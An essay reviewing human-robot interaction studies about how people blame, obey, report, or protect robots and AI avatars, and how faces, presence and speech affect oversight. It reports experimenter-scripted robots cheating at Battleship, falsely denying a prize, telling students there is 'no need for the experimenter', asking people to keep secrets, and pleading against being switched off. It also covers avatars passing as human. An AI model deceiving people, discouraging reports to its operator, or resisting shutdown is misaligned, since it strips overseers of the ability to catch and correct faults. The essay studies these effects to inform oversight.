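Onlookers judge a robot's cheating nearly as harshly as a person's. In *Smart Human, Smarter Robot*, Ullman, Leite and colleagues (2014) showed 179 people videos of either a man or a Nao robot playing the board game Battleship, once honestly and once cheating by moving a ship out of the line of fire. Cheating lowered the man's trustworthiness rating from 5.4 to 1.9 on a seven-point scale, and the robot's from 5.6 to 2.4. People rated the robot as slightly more intelligent when it cheated, and the man as slightly less.

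Ullman and colleagues suggest that people held the robot less accountable, partly because they rated its cheating as less intentional (5.3 against 5.8 for the man). The evidence for this is weak because cheating raised the intentionality ratings of both players, and the two increases did not differ significantly (p = 0.09).

### Who is to blame?

In *Do People Hold a Humanoid Robot Morally Accountable for the Harm It Causes?* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012), a robot denied people a prize they had won. Forty students each spent about 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot that a hidden researcher controlled. At the end, with no experimenter in the room, they had two minutes to spot listed items around them, and finding seven would earn them $20. All of them found at least seven, but Robovie announced that they had found only five.

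Most of the students argued with Robovie, and some accused it of lying or cheating, according to the University of Washington's *robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012). In interviews afterwards, 65% said Robovie was at least partly to blame. The sample was 40 people, so the true share could be anywhere from about 50% to 78%. The students held Robovie less accountable than a person, but more accountable than a vending machine that failed to give change.

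The robot's words may have raised that figure. According to the script in *Coding Manual for the Study* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2013), Robovie told students who kept objecting, "I am responsible for making this judgment." Some students may have accepted this. Earlier in the session, the experimenter had disagreed with Robovie about who planted a bonsai tree, then admitted that Robovie was right. This could have made students doubt their own count, or shown them that arguing with the robot was normal.

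People seem able to blame a robot without believing it has feelings. IEEE Spectrum's *Study Shows That Humans Attribute Moral Accountability to Robots* reports that half of the students thought Robovie was conscious, but only about 30% thought it had emotions. Since 65% blamed it, at least a third of all the students must have blamed it without thinking it had emotions.

Blame could make people either more or less likely to report a robot. It gives them a reason to complain, but if they see the robot as the culprit, they may argue with it instead of telling its operator. If a vending machine kept their change, most people would look for the owner's phone number rather than argue with the machine.

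The script also allowed Robovie to reply, "There is no need for the experimenter," if a student objected and asked for the experimenter. The number of students who asked, and the number who gave up after this reply, would be better evidence about reporting than the ratings of blame are.

### Keeping a robot's secret

*Will People Keep the Secret of a Humanoid Robot?* (Kahn et al., 2015) came closer to testing whether people report a robot. In this study of 81 adults, the robot Robovie gave a laboratory tour of about 20 minutes, during which it confided a "personal" failing and asked participants to keep it secret. The experimenter later asked them about it directly, with the robot still present. Robovie was highly sociable in one version and interacted in a more basic way in another. The study also included tours by a human guide who was as sociable as the first robot.

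The reported percentages fit three groups of 27 people, which would give these numbers:

| Guide | Kept the secret | People, if each group had 27 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human | 67% | 18 |
| Sociable robot | 59% | 16 |
| Basic robot | 11% | 3 |

The difference between the two versions of the robot is 48 percentage points (approximate 95% interval 23 to 66), which is large even at the lower end. Both versions had the same face and body, so these can't explain the difference. The 11% also shows that people don't keep quiet just because a machine asks them to.

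The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the sociable robot and the human. But with groups this small, the human's true rate could be anywhere from about 17 points lower than the robot's to 31 points higher, so the result doesn't show that people were equally loyal to both.

Horstmann and colleagues, by contrast, found that a friendly conversation did not significantly affect whether people switched a robot off. Their sessions were shorter, and their friendly robot mostly chatted about itself. Robovie shared a secret with people, which may create a sense of obligation that small talk does not. People would also have had to betray a confidence to tell the secret, but not to switch off a friendly robot. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

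The result is more worrying for oversight because these people withheld information even though the person running the session asked them for it directly. Most users of a faulty machine will never be asked, which makes it easier to say nothing.

The result is less worrying because anyone who told the experimenter had to do so in front of Robovie, much as Nass's students rated a computer's teaching on that same computer. Repeating the experiment with a second interview in another room would show whether politeness or loyalty explains the silence. More people should talk there if they were being polite, but the move should make little difference if they were being loyal.

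Participants also had little reason to think that silence would hurt anyone. People who would keep a robot's embarrassing secret might still report a fault that could injure the next visitor. Some participants may have assumed that the experimenter already knew about the failing, since the robot belonged to the laboratory. Others may have guessed that the study was about the secret and played along.

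People kept the human guide's secret too, so their silence about the robot may be largely ordinary discretion. Discretion makes sense towards a colleague, who has a reputation and perhaps a job to protect, but discretion about a robot keeps its operator from learning about a fault they could fix.

Telling a robot to its face that it did badly can be awkward, even when no secret is involved. The kitchen robot that dropped an egg asked people whether they would give it a job, and they could answer only yes or no, according to TechRadar's *We lie to robots to spare their nonexistent feelings, research finds*. A person who wanted to say "not yet" would probably find that choice uncomfortable.

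### A robot at a locked door

Security staff depend on people to challenge strangers as well as report them. In *Piggybacking Robots*, Booth and colleagues (2017) studied whether students would let a robot into a locked dormitory. Piggybacking means following an authorised person through a secure door, and they call the problem "overtrust" in the paper's full title. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), a paper on the ethics of social robots, cites the study.

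However, letting a robot into a building and reporting it are separate decisions. A wary student might let the robot in to avoid a scene and then phone security. Another might turn it away and tell nobody, leaving it free to try the next entrance. An experiment on reporting would need to record whether students reported the robot as well as whether they let it in.

### When a chatbot makes excuses

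Sympathy for a machine can also make people more willing to correct it. In *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), 244 people labelled 20 images with a chatbot's help. The chatbot was right about the first 12 and wrong about the last eight. It then apologised and blamed its working conditions, including poor cooling, dust and long hours.

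The researchers varied three features of the chatbot. It was either "Jamie", with a picture of a human silhouette, or "AI-Bot-002", with a picture of a robot. It either expressed sadness and blamed itself or stated the facts plainly, and it either used emojis or did not. Afterwards, people rated from 1 to 5 how willing they were to help the chatbot when it had trouble, for instance by correcting a wrong label.

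Emotional language raised willingness to help from 3.76 to 4.11 (p = 0.037), a small effect that accounts for under 2% of the variation between people. Neither the human name and picture nor the emojis had a significant overall effect on willingness to help. But all three features led people to comfort the chatbot more during the conversation.

The result counts against the idea that sympathy always weakens oversight, because people may see correcting a chatbot's labels as a way to help it. However, the researchers only asked whether people were willing to make corrections, and their question presented correction as a favour. People might have answered differently if asked whether they would tell the chatbot's owner that it had got eight labels in a row wrong.

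Someone who wants to help a chatbot may also fix its mistakes quietly, which leaves the owner with correct labels and no idea that the system is failing. But sympathy can also direct attention to the people in charge. One participant reported feeling "annoyance toward whoever was not cleaning the workspace". That person might well have complained to the owner about the dust, which was an invented excuse, rather than about the chatbot's errors.

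Li and colleagues also mention a study of how a chatbot's profile photo affects students' willingness to report misconduct. This is a different question from whether people will report the chatbot itself, since a friendly face could make people more willing to confide in a machine but less willing to complain about it.

### How to test reporting directly

None of the experiments described here compared whether people report the same fault in text, spoken, animated and physical versions of one AI system. A direct test would randomly assign people to one of these versions and have the system do something clearly wrong that could harm the next user, such as recording a false answer on a form. Everyone would have the same easy way to tell the operator, and nobody would prompt them to use it.

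The main result would be the share of people who reported the fault. Interviewers would ask participants at the end whether they had noticed the fault and whom they blamed, to separate people who missed it from people who noticed but didn't report it. Half of each group should be able to report only in the system's presence, and the other half only after leaving it, to show how much politeness keeps people from reporting.

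Such a study would have to be larger than most of the studies above. If 50% of people report the text version and 35% report the version with a face, researchers need about 170 people in each of those two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing people who report in front of the machine with people who report later would require more people.

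## Does appearance, physical presence or speech have the larger effect?

What a robot says probably affects people's behaviour more than how it looks. Being in the same room as the robot seems to have a modest effect, though not in every experiment. This ranking is tentative because it rests mostly on comparisons between separate experiments, many with fewer than 30 people per group.

### Why the cues are hard to separate

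A lifelike robot usually has a face, talks, makes humanlike gestures and is in the same room as the people who meet it. If they hesitate to switch it off, any of these features could be the reason. Comparing it with a silent metal box wouldn't show which one, because the box differs in several of these features at once, a problem researchers call a confound.

Comparisons between robots and humans have the same problem, because a person differs from a robot in voice and apparent authority as well as looks. Finding that people obey a man more than a Nao robot doesn't show that they would obey a more human-looking robot more.

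To isolate a cue, researchers have to change it and hold everything else steady. *The Physical Presence of a Robot Tutor Increases Cognitive Learning Gains* describes an experiment that came close to this. A hundred people solved puzzles. Three groups received occasional personalised advice from a robot, one through its voice alone, one through a video of it, and one with the robot in the room. Two other groups received random advice or none. Comparing the voice and video groups shows the effect of seeing the robot, and comparing the video and in-room groups shows the effect of its physical presence.

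Andriella and colleagues report that people learned more from the robot in the room than from the voice alone or the screen version, so the robot's presence added something beyond its words. But the experiment measured learning, and people may pay more attention to a tutor in the room without finding it harder to overrule.

### Appearance

Briggs, Gessell and colleagues (2014), in *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks*, tested whether a robot's looks affect how people respond when it protests. Twenty-seven students at Tufts University each ordered a robot to knock down towers of aluminium cans. Some commanded a humanoid Nao and others a non-humanoid iRobot Create, which the researchers had modified to be about the same size.

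Before the task began, a different Nao put the last can on a red tower and said how proud it was. When the student ordered the robot to destroy that tower, it objected that the other robot had only just built the tower. It objected again at the second order, begged and sobbed at the third, and set off towards the tower only at the fourth. Students had to knock down only one tower to complete the task, though they knew that more was better.

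Nine of the 13 students with the humanoid (69%) eventually had the red tower knocked down, compared with 11 of the 14 with the Create (79%). The difference was not significant (p = 0.45). With so few students, the true difference could be anywhere from a 40-percentage-point advantage for the humanoid in saving the tower to a 22-point advantage for the Create.

Appearance may have had more influence on whether students backed off temporarily. Eight of the 13 students with the humanoid turned away from the red tower after a protest, compared with five of the 14 with the Create. The gap of 26 percentage points could be chance (p = 0.17), but it would matter in practice if it were real.

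Briggs and colleagues conclude that a robot doesn't need to look human for people to take its protests seriously. Their title claims more about "actions" than the experiment can support, because both robots protested. Measuring the effect of actions would have required a robot that obeyed without complaint. Both groups had also watched the humanoid Nao build the tower, so students with the Create may have spared the tower out of sympathy for the Nao. The script also called for the robot to kneel and lower its head into its hand, which the Create can't physically do.

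Six of the seven students who left the red tower standing explained why. Five mentioned the robot's distress or their own unease, and the sixth doubted that the robot would ever obey. The students rated the two robots as about equally person-like, but thought the Nao was more obliged to follow their instructions (7.0 against 5.2 on a nine-point scale). This may be because people more readily assign duties to something that resembles a person. If so, a human-like body could make an operator more insistent as well as more sympathetic.

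Haring and colleagues compared robots that behaved almost identically. Volunteers practised spotting hostile vehicles in blurry radar images while a coach gave feedback. Made-up scores on the screen placed them just above the pass mark, and they could ask to move on to a test at any time. The coach urged them to keep practising the first four times they asked, and the fifth request ended the session. The researchers measured how long people worked between the first and fifth requests.

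All the robots used the same lines and the same synthetic voice. The first study had 60 civilians from a US university campus. The second had 91 cadets from the US Air Force Academy, whom the researchers expected to be more used to following orders. The second study also added Baxter, a humanoid robot about six feet tall, in case the other two robots had seemed too small and cute to have authority.

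| Coach | ABOT score | Civilians | Cadets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human | – | 1,292 seconds | 1,656 seconds |
| Nao | 45.9 | 574 seconds | 527 seconds |
| Baxter | 27.3 | not tested | 469 seconds |
| Modified Roomba | 0.37 | 588 seconds | 685 seconds |

People worked at least twice as long for the human as for any robot. How long they worked did not differ significantly between robots, even though the Nao looks far more human than the Roomba. People found the vehicles just as accurately for a robot coach as for a human one, so they took about as much care for both.

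The civilian study alone can't rule out an effect of looks. The Nao and the Roomba differed by 13 seconds, or 0.03 standard deviations (written d = 0.03), where one standard deviation is the typical spread between people. With 20 people per robot, the standard error of d is about

√(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ 0.32

The 95% confidence interval extends roughly 0.6 standard deviations either side of the estimate, so the data are consistent with a medium effect (0.5 by convention) in either direction. In this study, 0.6 standard deviations is about four and a half minutes of extra work, nearly half the time that people gave either robot.

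The cadet study narrows the range of plausible effects. Cadets worked 157 seconds longer for the Roomba than for the Nao, the opposite of what one would expect if a human-like body added authority. When the two studies are averaged, with more weight on the more precise one, participants worked about 97 seconds longer for the Roomba. The approximate 95% interval runs from 77 seconds longer for the Nao to 271 seconds longer for the Roomba. A medium effect in the Nao's favour therefore seems unlikely, provided that civilians and cadets react to the two robots in much the same way.

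The human's lead is harder to interpret because the cadets may have been deferring to their human coach's rank. She was in her fourth year at the academy, while most of them were in their first. Neither study included a group without a coach, so people might have done some of their roughly ten minutes of practice with the robots even without one.

Other comparisons gave similar results. In the file-renaming experiments by Geiskkovitch and colleagues, people obeyed a computer server with flashing lights about as much as they obeyed a Nao robot. According to Andriella and colleagues, one study found no significant difference in trust between a robot and a smart speaker, which also talks and sits in the room but has no face or limbs. However, participants in that study were more willing to keep using the robot after the system failed. A body may therefore make people more willing to keep using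 a faulty machine, even if they don't trust it more.

A machine's shape can also affect people's behaviour when the machine has no face and doesn't speak. Faber and colleagues compared two versions of a robotic service table that differed only in height. Similar numbers of students picked up its tablet (17 of 22 with the short table, 15 of 22 with the tall one), but those with the short table answered more questions. They also felt less discomfort (1.87 against 2.74 on a nine-point scale), while ratings of warmth and competence barely differed. So appearance can matter for reasons other than human-likeness, such as whether a machine makes people uneasy.

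None of these robots looks much like a person. Haring and colleagues suggest testing an android such as the Geminoid. Photorealistic faces might also have effects that a plastic head does not.

### Physical presence

The civilians in Haring's first study worked for an average of 936 seconds with the coach in the room and 700 seconds with the coach on live video. The difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054), and just reached it (p = 0.047) after the researchers adjusted for how long each person had practised before first asking to stop.

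The two results are practically the same, so treating one as "no effect" and the other as "an effect" would be a mistake. Before that adjustment, the approximate 95% interval for the difference runs from about zero to eight minutes. Presence probably made people work longer, but it had no clear effect on how many images they examined (p = 0.18).

These averages include the human coach. With only ten people in each combination of coach and location, the study can't show whether a robot gains as much from being in the room as a person does. Haring and colleagues dropped the video condition from their second study because presence had made so little difference.

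The comparison was modelled on an earlier experiment in which people moved books around with a humanoid robot that was either in the room or on live video. People greeted the robot and cooperated with it in both versions, but when it was in the room they were more likely to carry out an unusual request and gave it more personal space.

People may have complied less with the robot on video because they misread its gestures on a flat screen. The researchers tested this by adding depth information to the video, and people still complied more with the robot in the room. In this experiment, presence made no difference to ordinary cooperation but did affect whether people went along with an odd request. Odd requests are the ones that matter for oversight, because people have reason to question them.

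*The benefit of being physically present*, a survey of 33 experiments, found that robots were more persuasive, and people viewed them more positively, when they were in the room than when they appeared on a screen. A robot on a screen had no such advantage over an animated character, which suggests that being present helps a robot more than having a body does. The survey tallied only the direction of the effects, so it doesn't show how large the advantage is.

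Physical presence did not make a difference in every experiment. In the drone experiment by Holbrook and colleagues, participants changed their answers as often for a robot on a screen as for one in the room. Andriella and colleagues also mention a study in which people trusted a robot no more than its virtual counterpart. Trust in the robot rose over later sessions, though, so experiments lasting half an hour could miss part of the effect.

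The kind of task may explain some of the disagreement. Holbrook's robot only had to say whether it agreed, which it could do equally well from a screen. Giving up is more awkward when a coach is in the room, and an odd request is harder to refuse in person. If this explanation is right, presence should matter more when people have to refuse a machine than when they are only weighing its advice.

### Speech

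"Speech" can mean that a machine has a voice, or it can mean what the machine says. The robot experiments mostly tested the latter, and they produced some of the largest differences in behaviour. A plea raised the share of people who left Horstmann's Nao on by 28 percentage points, and a more sociable manner raised the share who kept Robovie's secret by 48. (Friendly small talk made no significant difference in Horstmann's experiment.)

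Both differences are much larger than the 9 points between the humanoid and the Create. But a fair comparison of appearance and speech would need changes of similar strength. Begging for one's life is about as strong as a spoken cue gets, while a Nao is only a moderately human-like robot. Without a common unit for cues, it isn't obvious how to judge when two changes are equally strong.

An experiment could test all three cues on the same task by comparing eight versions of one system, with or without a human-like appearance, in the room or on a screen, and speaking or writing. With 16 people per version, or 128 in total, each cue would divide the participants into two groups of 64, which would give about an 80% chance of detecting a medium effect. Testing whether the cues strengthen one another would require many more people.

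Evidence on chatbots also suggests that people can treat a machine socially even if it doesn't look human. In *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots*, Jayathilake and Ma (2026) reviewed 35 studies of people under 18 using chatbots based on large language models. They argue that coherent conversation is enough to make children attribute human qualities to a chatbot, whatever it looks like. In ten of the studies, the chatbot's design included non-human characters, such as an emu, a penguin or a friendly tree, or media with synchronized speech and movement. Children still responded to such characters as if they were alive.

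This is only limited evidence that speech has a larger effect than appearance. A talking penguin isn't human, but it may well have eyes, a mouth and a voice, which Lombard and Xu would count as primary social cues. To show that conversation alone is enough, a study would need a chatbot with none of these cues.

The review's method also favoured conversation. Jayathilake and Ma concentrated on how the chatbot's behaviour during the exchange triggered anthropomorphism, rather than on fixed features such as a name or an avatar, so their review can't show that those features matter less. Most of the 35 studies were short, and only three were purely quantitative.

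Children may differ from adults in how readily they see a mind in a machine. Experiments by Chen and colleagues on companion videos showed that attributing human qualities to a chatbot is different from failing to correct it.

### Seeing and hearing a victim

Researchers can also study these cues with variations on Milgram's obedience experiment, in which an experimenter asks people to hurt a lifelike figure. An operator ordered to shut down a protesting avatar is in a somewhat similar position.

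Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006), in *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, used a virtual woman as the learner. All 34 participants knew that neither she nor the shocks were real. Twenty-three saw and heard her throughout. She complained as the shocks grew stronger, demanded to stop, and finally slumped forward. The other 11 met her briefly before a screen hid her, and her answers then appeared as text.

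Six of the 23 people who could see her stopped before the last shock, and none of the 11 in the text group did. If the two versions had made no difference, all six would still have been in the larger group about 7.5% of the time, so this comparison is suggestive at best. Stronger evidence is that 12 people in the visible group said they had wanted to stop, compared with one in the text group (p = 0.01).

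People who could see the woman also hesitated when she failed to answer a question near the end. The rules counted a failure to answer as a mistake, but these participants waited a median of 23 seconds before declaring the answer wrong, compared with 7 seconds in the text group. Eight of them repeated the question, as if she might not have heard it.

This comparison can't show whether seeing a figure is enough to make people gentler towards it. The hidden woman never protested, even in writing, so the two groups differed in sight, sound and what she said. Slater and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether written protests, or her voice alone, would have had the same effect. In a pilot with three people, she was visible but silent and showed no discomfort, yet one of them still thought he saw signs of it.

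Dambrun and Vatiné (2010), in *Reopening the study of extreme social behaviors*, used video instead of an animated figure and varied the victim's visibility and ethnicity. People again obeyed more when the victim was hidden. They reported less anxiety and distress when he was North African than when he shared their own origin. Both victims were human, so this difference came from the group the victim seemed to belong to. If the same holds for avatars, an avatar's apparent ethnicity could affect how readily some people stop it.

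A later virtual version had a student as the victim. The researchers animated the figure with movements recorded from a real actor (Gonzalez Franco and Slater, *Would You Give a Virtual Electric Shock to an Avatar?*). Only six of the 40 participants asked to quit (Gonzalez-Franco, Slater and colleagues, 2018, *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication*).

Many of the others tried to help the victim avoid a shock by reading the right answer out more loudly than the wrong ones. Twenty people who read the same words with no victim in the room put less emphasis on the right answer, so the fact that it was printed in capitals doesn't fully explain the difference in volume. Everyone in the main experiment saw the victim, so it can't show what seeing him contributed. It does show that people can follow an order and undermine it at the same time. An operator who feels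 sorry for a lifelike system might likewise carry out a shutdown slowly or incompletely without refusing.

### What the studies show when combined

Most of these experiments are too small to be conclusive on their own. In *A meta-analysis on the effectiveness of anthropomorphism in human-robot interaction*, Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch (2021) pooled 78 studies with about 6,000 participants and found that human-like design had a medium positive effect overall. Most of the studies measured how people perceived robots, and fewer measured attitudes, feelings or behaviour.

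Attitudes towards robots generally improved with human-like design. But the researchers found no positive effect on empathy, perceived safety or how well people performed a task with the robot. The task result fits the experiments by Briggs and Haring, in which a more human-like body made no clear difference to people's behaviour.

The lack of an effect on empathy fits poorly with the mind-perception explanation, which predicts that people will feel more empathy for a robot that looks more human. It is easier to explain if people respond mainly to signs of distress, because a robot can have a human shape without showing any.

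The meta-analysis is an imperfect guide to oversight because task performance differs from willingness to stop a robot, and a "positive" effect can be bad for oversight if it means that people like a faulty machine more. The overall average also covers human-like design in general, so it doesn't separate the effect of looks from that of speech. Human-like design helped consistently when the robot's purpose was social, and less reliably in other settings. The same face may therefore change people's reactions more on a companion robot than on a warehouse robot.

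## Do realistic artificial faces win more trust?

People often can't tell a computer-generated face from a photograph of a real person, and in some studies they rate the generated faces as slightly more trustworthy. Participants in those studies judged pictures of strangers without knowing which were artificial, whereas someone supervising an AI system usually knows that its face is artificial. The few studies of that situation suggest that people respond less warmly to such a face.

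### The uncanny valley

In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people like robots more as the robots become more human-like, until they look almost human and seem eerie. He thought liking would then drop sharply before rising again for a figure that looks fully human. He called this drop the uncanny valley. One example was an artificial hand that looks real until someone shakes it and finds it cold. Mori also expected movement to make the drop deeper.

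Mori's curve was a conjecture, but later research supports parts of it. *When fakes feel real* (Washburn, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which people found early computer-generated faces eerie and much less alive than real ones. According to *Wait for It* (Arora, Lodha and Siddharth, 2026), Thaler and colleagues (2020) found that virtual characters with a more human appearance seemed both more human and more eerie. In the experiments on switching off and obeying robots, most of the robots look too little like people to test Mori's idea.

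The drop may not apply to a face that passes as real, because someone who notices nothing odd just sees a person. Mori's account implies that people should trust a slightly flawed avatar less than a cartoon, and a flawless one about as much as a human. It gives no reason to trust a generated face more than a real one.

### Photographs of people who don't exist

In *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*, Nightingale and Farid (2022) found that people rated generated faces as more trustworthy-looking than real ones. They mixed photographs with faces from StyleGAN2, an image generator made by Nvidia. People sorted them correctly 48% of the time, about the same as guessing. Another 223 people rated how trustworthy the faces looked on a scale from 1 to 7, and the generated faces averaged 4.82, compared with 4.48 for the real ones.

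The gap of 0.34 points is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small and doesn't appear in every study. In *Associative Memory and Trustworthiness of Artificial Faces in Young and Older Adults* (Alberts and Castel, 2025), young adults rated artificial faces as less trustworthy than real ones, while older adults rated the two equally. Alberts and Castel also linked some of the faces to scams, which may have made people warier than portraits alone would.

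A likely reason for the advantage is that generated faces look average. Image generators favour the features most common in the photographs they learn from. People process a typical face more easily and find it familiar, which tends to make it seem trustworthy. If this is right, people should trust an equally ordinary real face just as much, and an avatar modelled on a distinctive-looking actor would not have the advantage.

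Typical faces may also look more real. *AI Hyperrealism* reports an experiment in which 124 adults judged White AI faces to be human more often than they did real faces. The participants who made the most mistakes were the most confident. Washburn and colleagues note that a reanalysis of Nightingale and Farid's data also found that AI faces were judged human more often than real ones, but only for White faces. Image generators may be better at producing White faces because they learn mostly from them.

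### The brain's response to generated faces

Nautilus' *What Goes on in Our Brains When We See an AI Face* (2026) reported on the brain-scanning experiment by Washburn and colleagues. They told participants that some of the faces were fake, then showed each person 40 photographs and 40 StyleGAN2 faces. Participants rated every face on an 11-point scale, which the researchers converted to run from −5 (certainly fake) to 5 (certainly real). The average ratings from 147 people were:

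| Age group | Real faces | Generated faces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18 to 37 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| 60 to 89 | 0.17 | 1.28 |

Each point stands for 10 percentage points of confidence, so younger adults considered a generated face only 2.5 percentage points more likely to be real than a photograph, while for older adults the gap was 11 percentage points. Natalie Ebner, who led the research, said that people are "actually worse than just guessing", according to the University of Florida's *Deepfake faces appear “hyperreal.” These brain scans may explain why* (2026). That fairly describes the older group, but the younger group was only slightly worse than guessing.

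The researchers also drew the real photographs at random but chose the generated faces by hand from a much larger pool, leaving out any with obvious flaws. This meant that only the real set could include odd-looking faces. A scammer or an avatar company would also pick the best image, so the comparison is realistic in that respect, but it doesn't show that a typical generated face looks more real than a photograph.

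In the 126 people with usable scans, the anterior insula, which helps the brain pick out important or suspicious information, was less active when they looked at generated faces than at real ones. It was also less active the more real a face seemed. Washburn and colleagues interpret this as a muted warning signal. But the scans can't show whether the weaker signal made the faces seem real or reflected a judgement people had already made. The region's response did not differ significantly between the age groups, so it doesn't explain why generated faces fooled older adults so much more.

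Nautilus suggests that AI faces may have crossed the uncanny valley. That is plausible for still images, but the participants rated how real the faces looked, not how eerie or trustworthy they were, and many real faces look untrustworthy.

### Face to face on a video call

If Mori was right about movement, a face that passes as real in a still image could become unsettling once it starts to blink, listen and answer questions.

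On 1 October 2026, Tavus, a video avatar company, announced a model that generates a person's face, voice and replies during a live call. Tavus' *Griffin* reports that after a one-minute call, 48% of people believed they had talked to a real human, compared with at most 2% for earlier systems. The company says this is the first time a model has passed a real-time video Turing test, which measures whether people mistake a machine for a human.

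*ИИ научился притворяться человеком настолько хорошо* (Antipov, 2026) gives the fullest account of the test. Tavus recruited people from the US and Europe through an independent research platform and told them they would spend a minute talking to another participant about their plans for the year. Afterwards they answered questions about the conversation, including how much they trusted their partner. The survey asked only at the end whether they had thought their partner might be an AI. Of the 54 participants, 26 took the model, Griffin-Lite, for a person, compared with one of 41 for Tavus's previous system.

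With 54 people, the true share could be anywhere from about 35% to 61%, and even the low end is far above the older system's result. The 48% doesn't show that people were only guessing, because each participant met only one partner and had every reason to expect a person. Even so, 28 of them recognised Tavus's AI. In a three-party Turing test, a judge talks to a person and a machine and has to say which is which, so a machine that people couldn't tell apart from a human would be chosen as the human half the time. UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* reports that judges in a text version of this test chose GPT-4.5, an older language model, 73% of the time. To interpret Tavus's 48%, we would need to know how many people mistake a real stranger for an AI in the same kind of call.

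Antipov also points out that Tavus ran the test itself, that the calls were short, and that nobody was trying to expose the machine. A supervisor who works with an avatar every day would have much longer to notice something odd.

Griffin-Lite is available only to a small group of trusted testers. Tavus says it is holding back a wider release because people could too easily mistake the model for a human, and it is building a feature that makes the AI identify itself (张, 2026, *首次通过“视频图灵测试”，新AI模型在视频对话中的表现几可乱真*). The model can animate a figure from a single photograph. If that photograph shows a real person, the face won't have the averaged look that may explain why people trust generated portraits.

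### Believing, knowing or being unsure

A person looking at an artificial face may believe it is human, know it is artificial, or be unsure. Oversight works differently in each case, and the evidence is different too.

People who mistake an AI's face for a human one can't decide to switch the AI off, because they don't know there is one. They might still correct a mistake, but they would think a person had made it, and they would complain about a rude employee rather than a faulty system. In *Creating Fake People is a Terrible Idea* (Nautilus, 2026), the neuroscientist Anil Seth can't think of a single legitimate use for an avatar that people can't distinguish from a person. Seth is mainly worried about scams, loneliness and the loss of public trust, but the argument also applies to oversight, because people who trust a hidden AI are in no position to supervise it.

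People seem to respond less warmly to a face when they believe it is artificial. In *Deepfake smiles matter less*, Eiserbeck, Maier and colleagues (2023) showed 30 people photographs of real faces but told them that some were fake. Calling a face fake made its smile look less positive, and people took longer to evaluate it. De Freitas and colleagues found something similar when they told people that a photograph of a person showed an advanced robot.

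People may also discount what an AI says. *A moral Turing test* asked participants whether they agreed with a justification for a choice, and to guess whether a person or a language model had written it. They agreed less with justifications they believed came from an AI, whoever had written them. But the participants formed these beliefs themselves, so they may have attributed justifications to an AI because they disliked them. The experiment used text, so it doesn't show whether a friendly face would reduce the bias.

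A face's design can still affect trust when people know the face is artificial. Barrow and Moore (2025) tested this in *The Influence of Facial Features on the Perceived Trustworthiness* with Furhat, a robot head that projects an animated face onto a mask. Thirty-two people sat in front of it and saw eight faces that differed in eye size, eye shape and eyebrow thickness. They rated how much they trusted each face and then played a trust game, in which a player can give tokens to a partner, the tokens multiply, and the partner decides how many to return.

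Participants trusted faces with round eyes more than faces with narrow eyes, rating them higher (about 4.3 versus 3.7 out of 7 on average) and risking more tokens on them. Eye size made no overall difference, although the researchers had expected larger eyes to increase trust because people tend to trust baby-faced adults. Some participants said that the large eyes looked "alien in appearance". The most trusted face had small, round eyes and thin eyebrows.

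The game makes this stronger evidence than ratings alone, but participants never spoke to the robot or learned how many tokens it returned. Seeing eight faces in a row also draws attention to small differences that someone who meets only one robot might never notice. No face was photorealistic, so the experiment shows that a known robot's features can affect trust but doesn't test whether realism does.

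People who are unsure are harder to study because many don't stay unsure for long. More than half of Tavus's participants never considered that their partner might be an AI, and the others usually became suspicious within the first 20 seconds. Those who took the avatar for a person were 79% confident on average, and those who recognised it as an AI were 81% confident, so confidence was almost no guide to who was right.

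Someone who is still unsure whether a face is human has a reason to treat it as human, because hanging up on a real person is rude and being polite to a machine does almost no harm. Even a small chance that the face belongs to a person could therefore make people slower to interrupt or dismiss it. Tavus measured what people believed about their partner but did not measure whether they would have cut the call short.

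### When behaviour falls short of the face

A realistic face may also lead people to expect more than the system can do. Nowak and Biocca (2003), who measured social presence rather than trust, found that people felt more of it with less human-like avatars than with highly human-like ones. As Arora and colleagues describe the result, the realistic avatars may have set up expectations that their behaviour didn't meet. But avatars from 2003 would look crude today, so the most realistic ones may simply have been uncanny.

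More direct evidence comes from research that Barrow and Moore cite. People lost a great deal of trust in a robot when its abilities did not match what they expected, especially after mistakes.

Replying too slowly is one of the easiest ways for a lifelike figure to disappoint people. The gap between speakers in English conversation averages about a quarter of a second, but the virtual reality avatar that Arora and colleagues tested on 18 people took about two seconds to reply. The avatar seemed more lifelike when it filled the pause with gestures, such as tapping its fingers, than when a loading symbol appeared above its head, because the symbol reminded people that they were talking to software.

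Companies that sell avatars also say that a realistic appearance isn't enough. Tavus warns that near-human realism can cause discomfort and distrust. Anam, a competitor, cites a blind study with 178 participants in which responsiveness predicted people's experience better than visual quality did. Anam advertises the speed of its avatars, so it has an interest in that result.

Disappointment could make people more careful, as the expectation explanation predicts, but not necessarily about the right things. Users can't tell from a late reply or a strange blink whether the answer is correct. If a company fixes these flaws, users may become less careful even though the system makes as many errors as before.

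A realistic listener can also seem to understand more than it does. On a benchmark built from real video calls, Griffin-Lite scored 3.83 out of 5 for its own reactions, close to the human score of 3.92. It scored 3.73 for noticing the other person's pauses, expressions and other signals, while people scored 4.20. A user could take a well-timed nod to mean that the system has understood an instruction when it has not.

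### From a trust rating to an intervention

A trustworthiness rating of a photograph measures a first impression of a stranger, which may matter when someone has no other information. Barrow and Moore cite research in which courts found baby-faced defendants guilty less often, so a face can affect how people respond to alleged wrongdoing as well as how they rate photographs.

The rating can't show how people will respond once the system makes a mistake, because raters in these studies had no output to check, had no off switch, and faced no consequences for trusting the wrong face. An overseer can see, at least some of the time, whether the system's answers are right, and that evidence should gradually outweigh a first impression. This may take a while, as suggested by De Visser and colleagues' finding that people lost trust in a failing human-like adviser more slowly.

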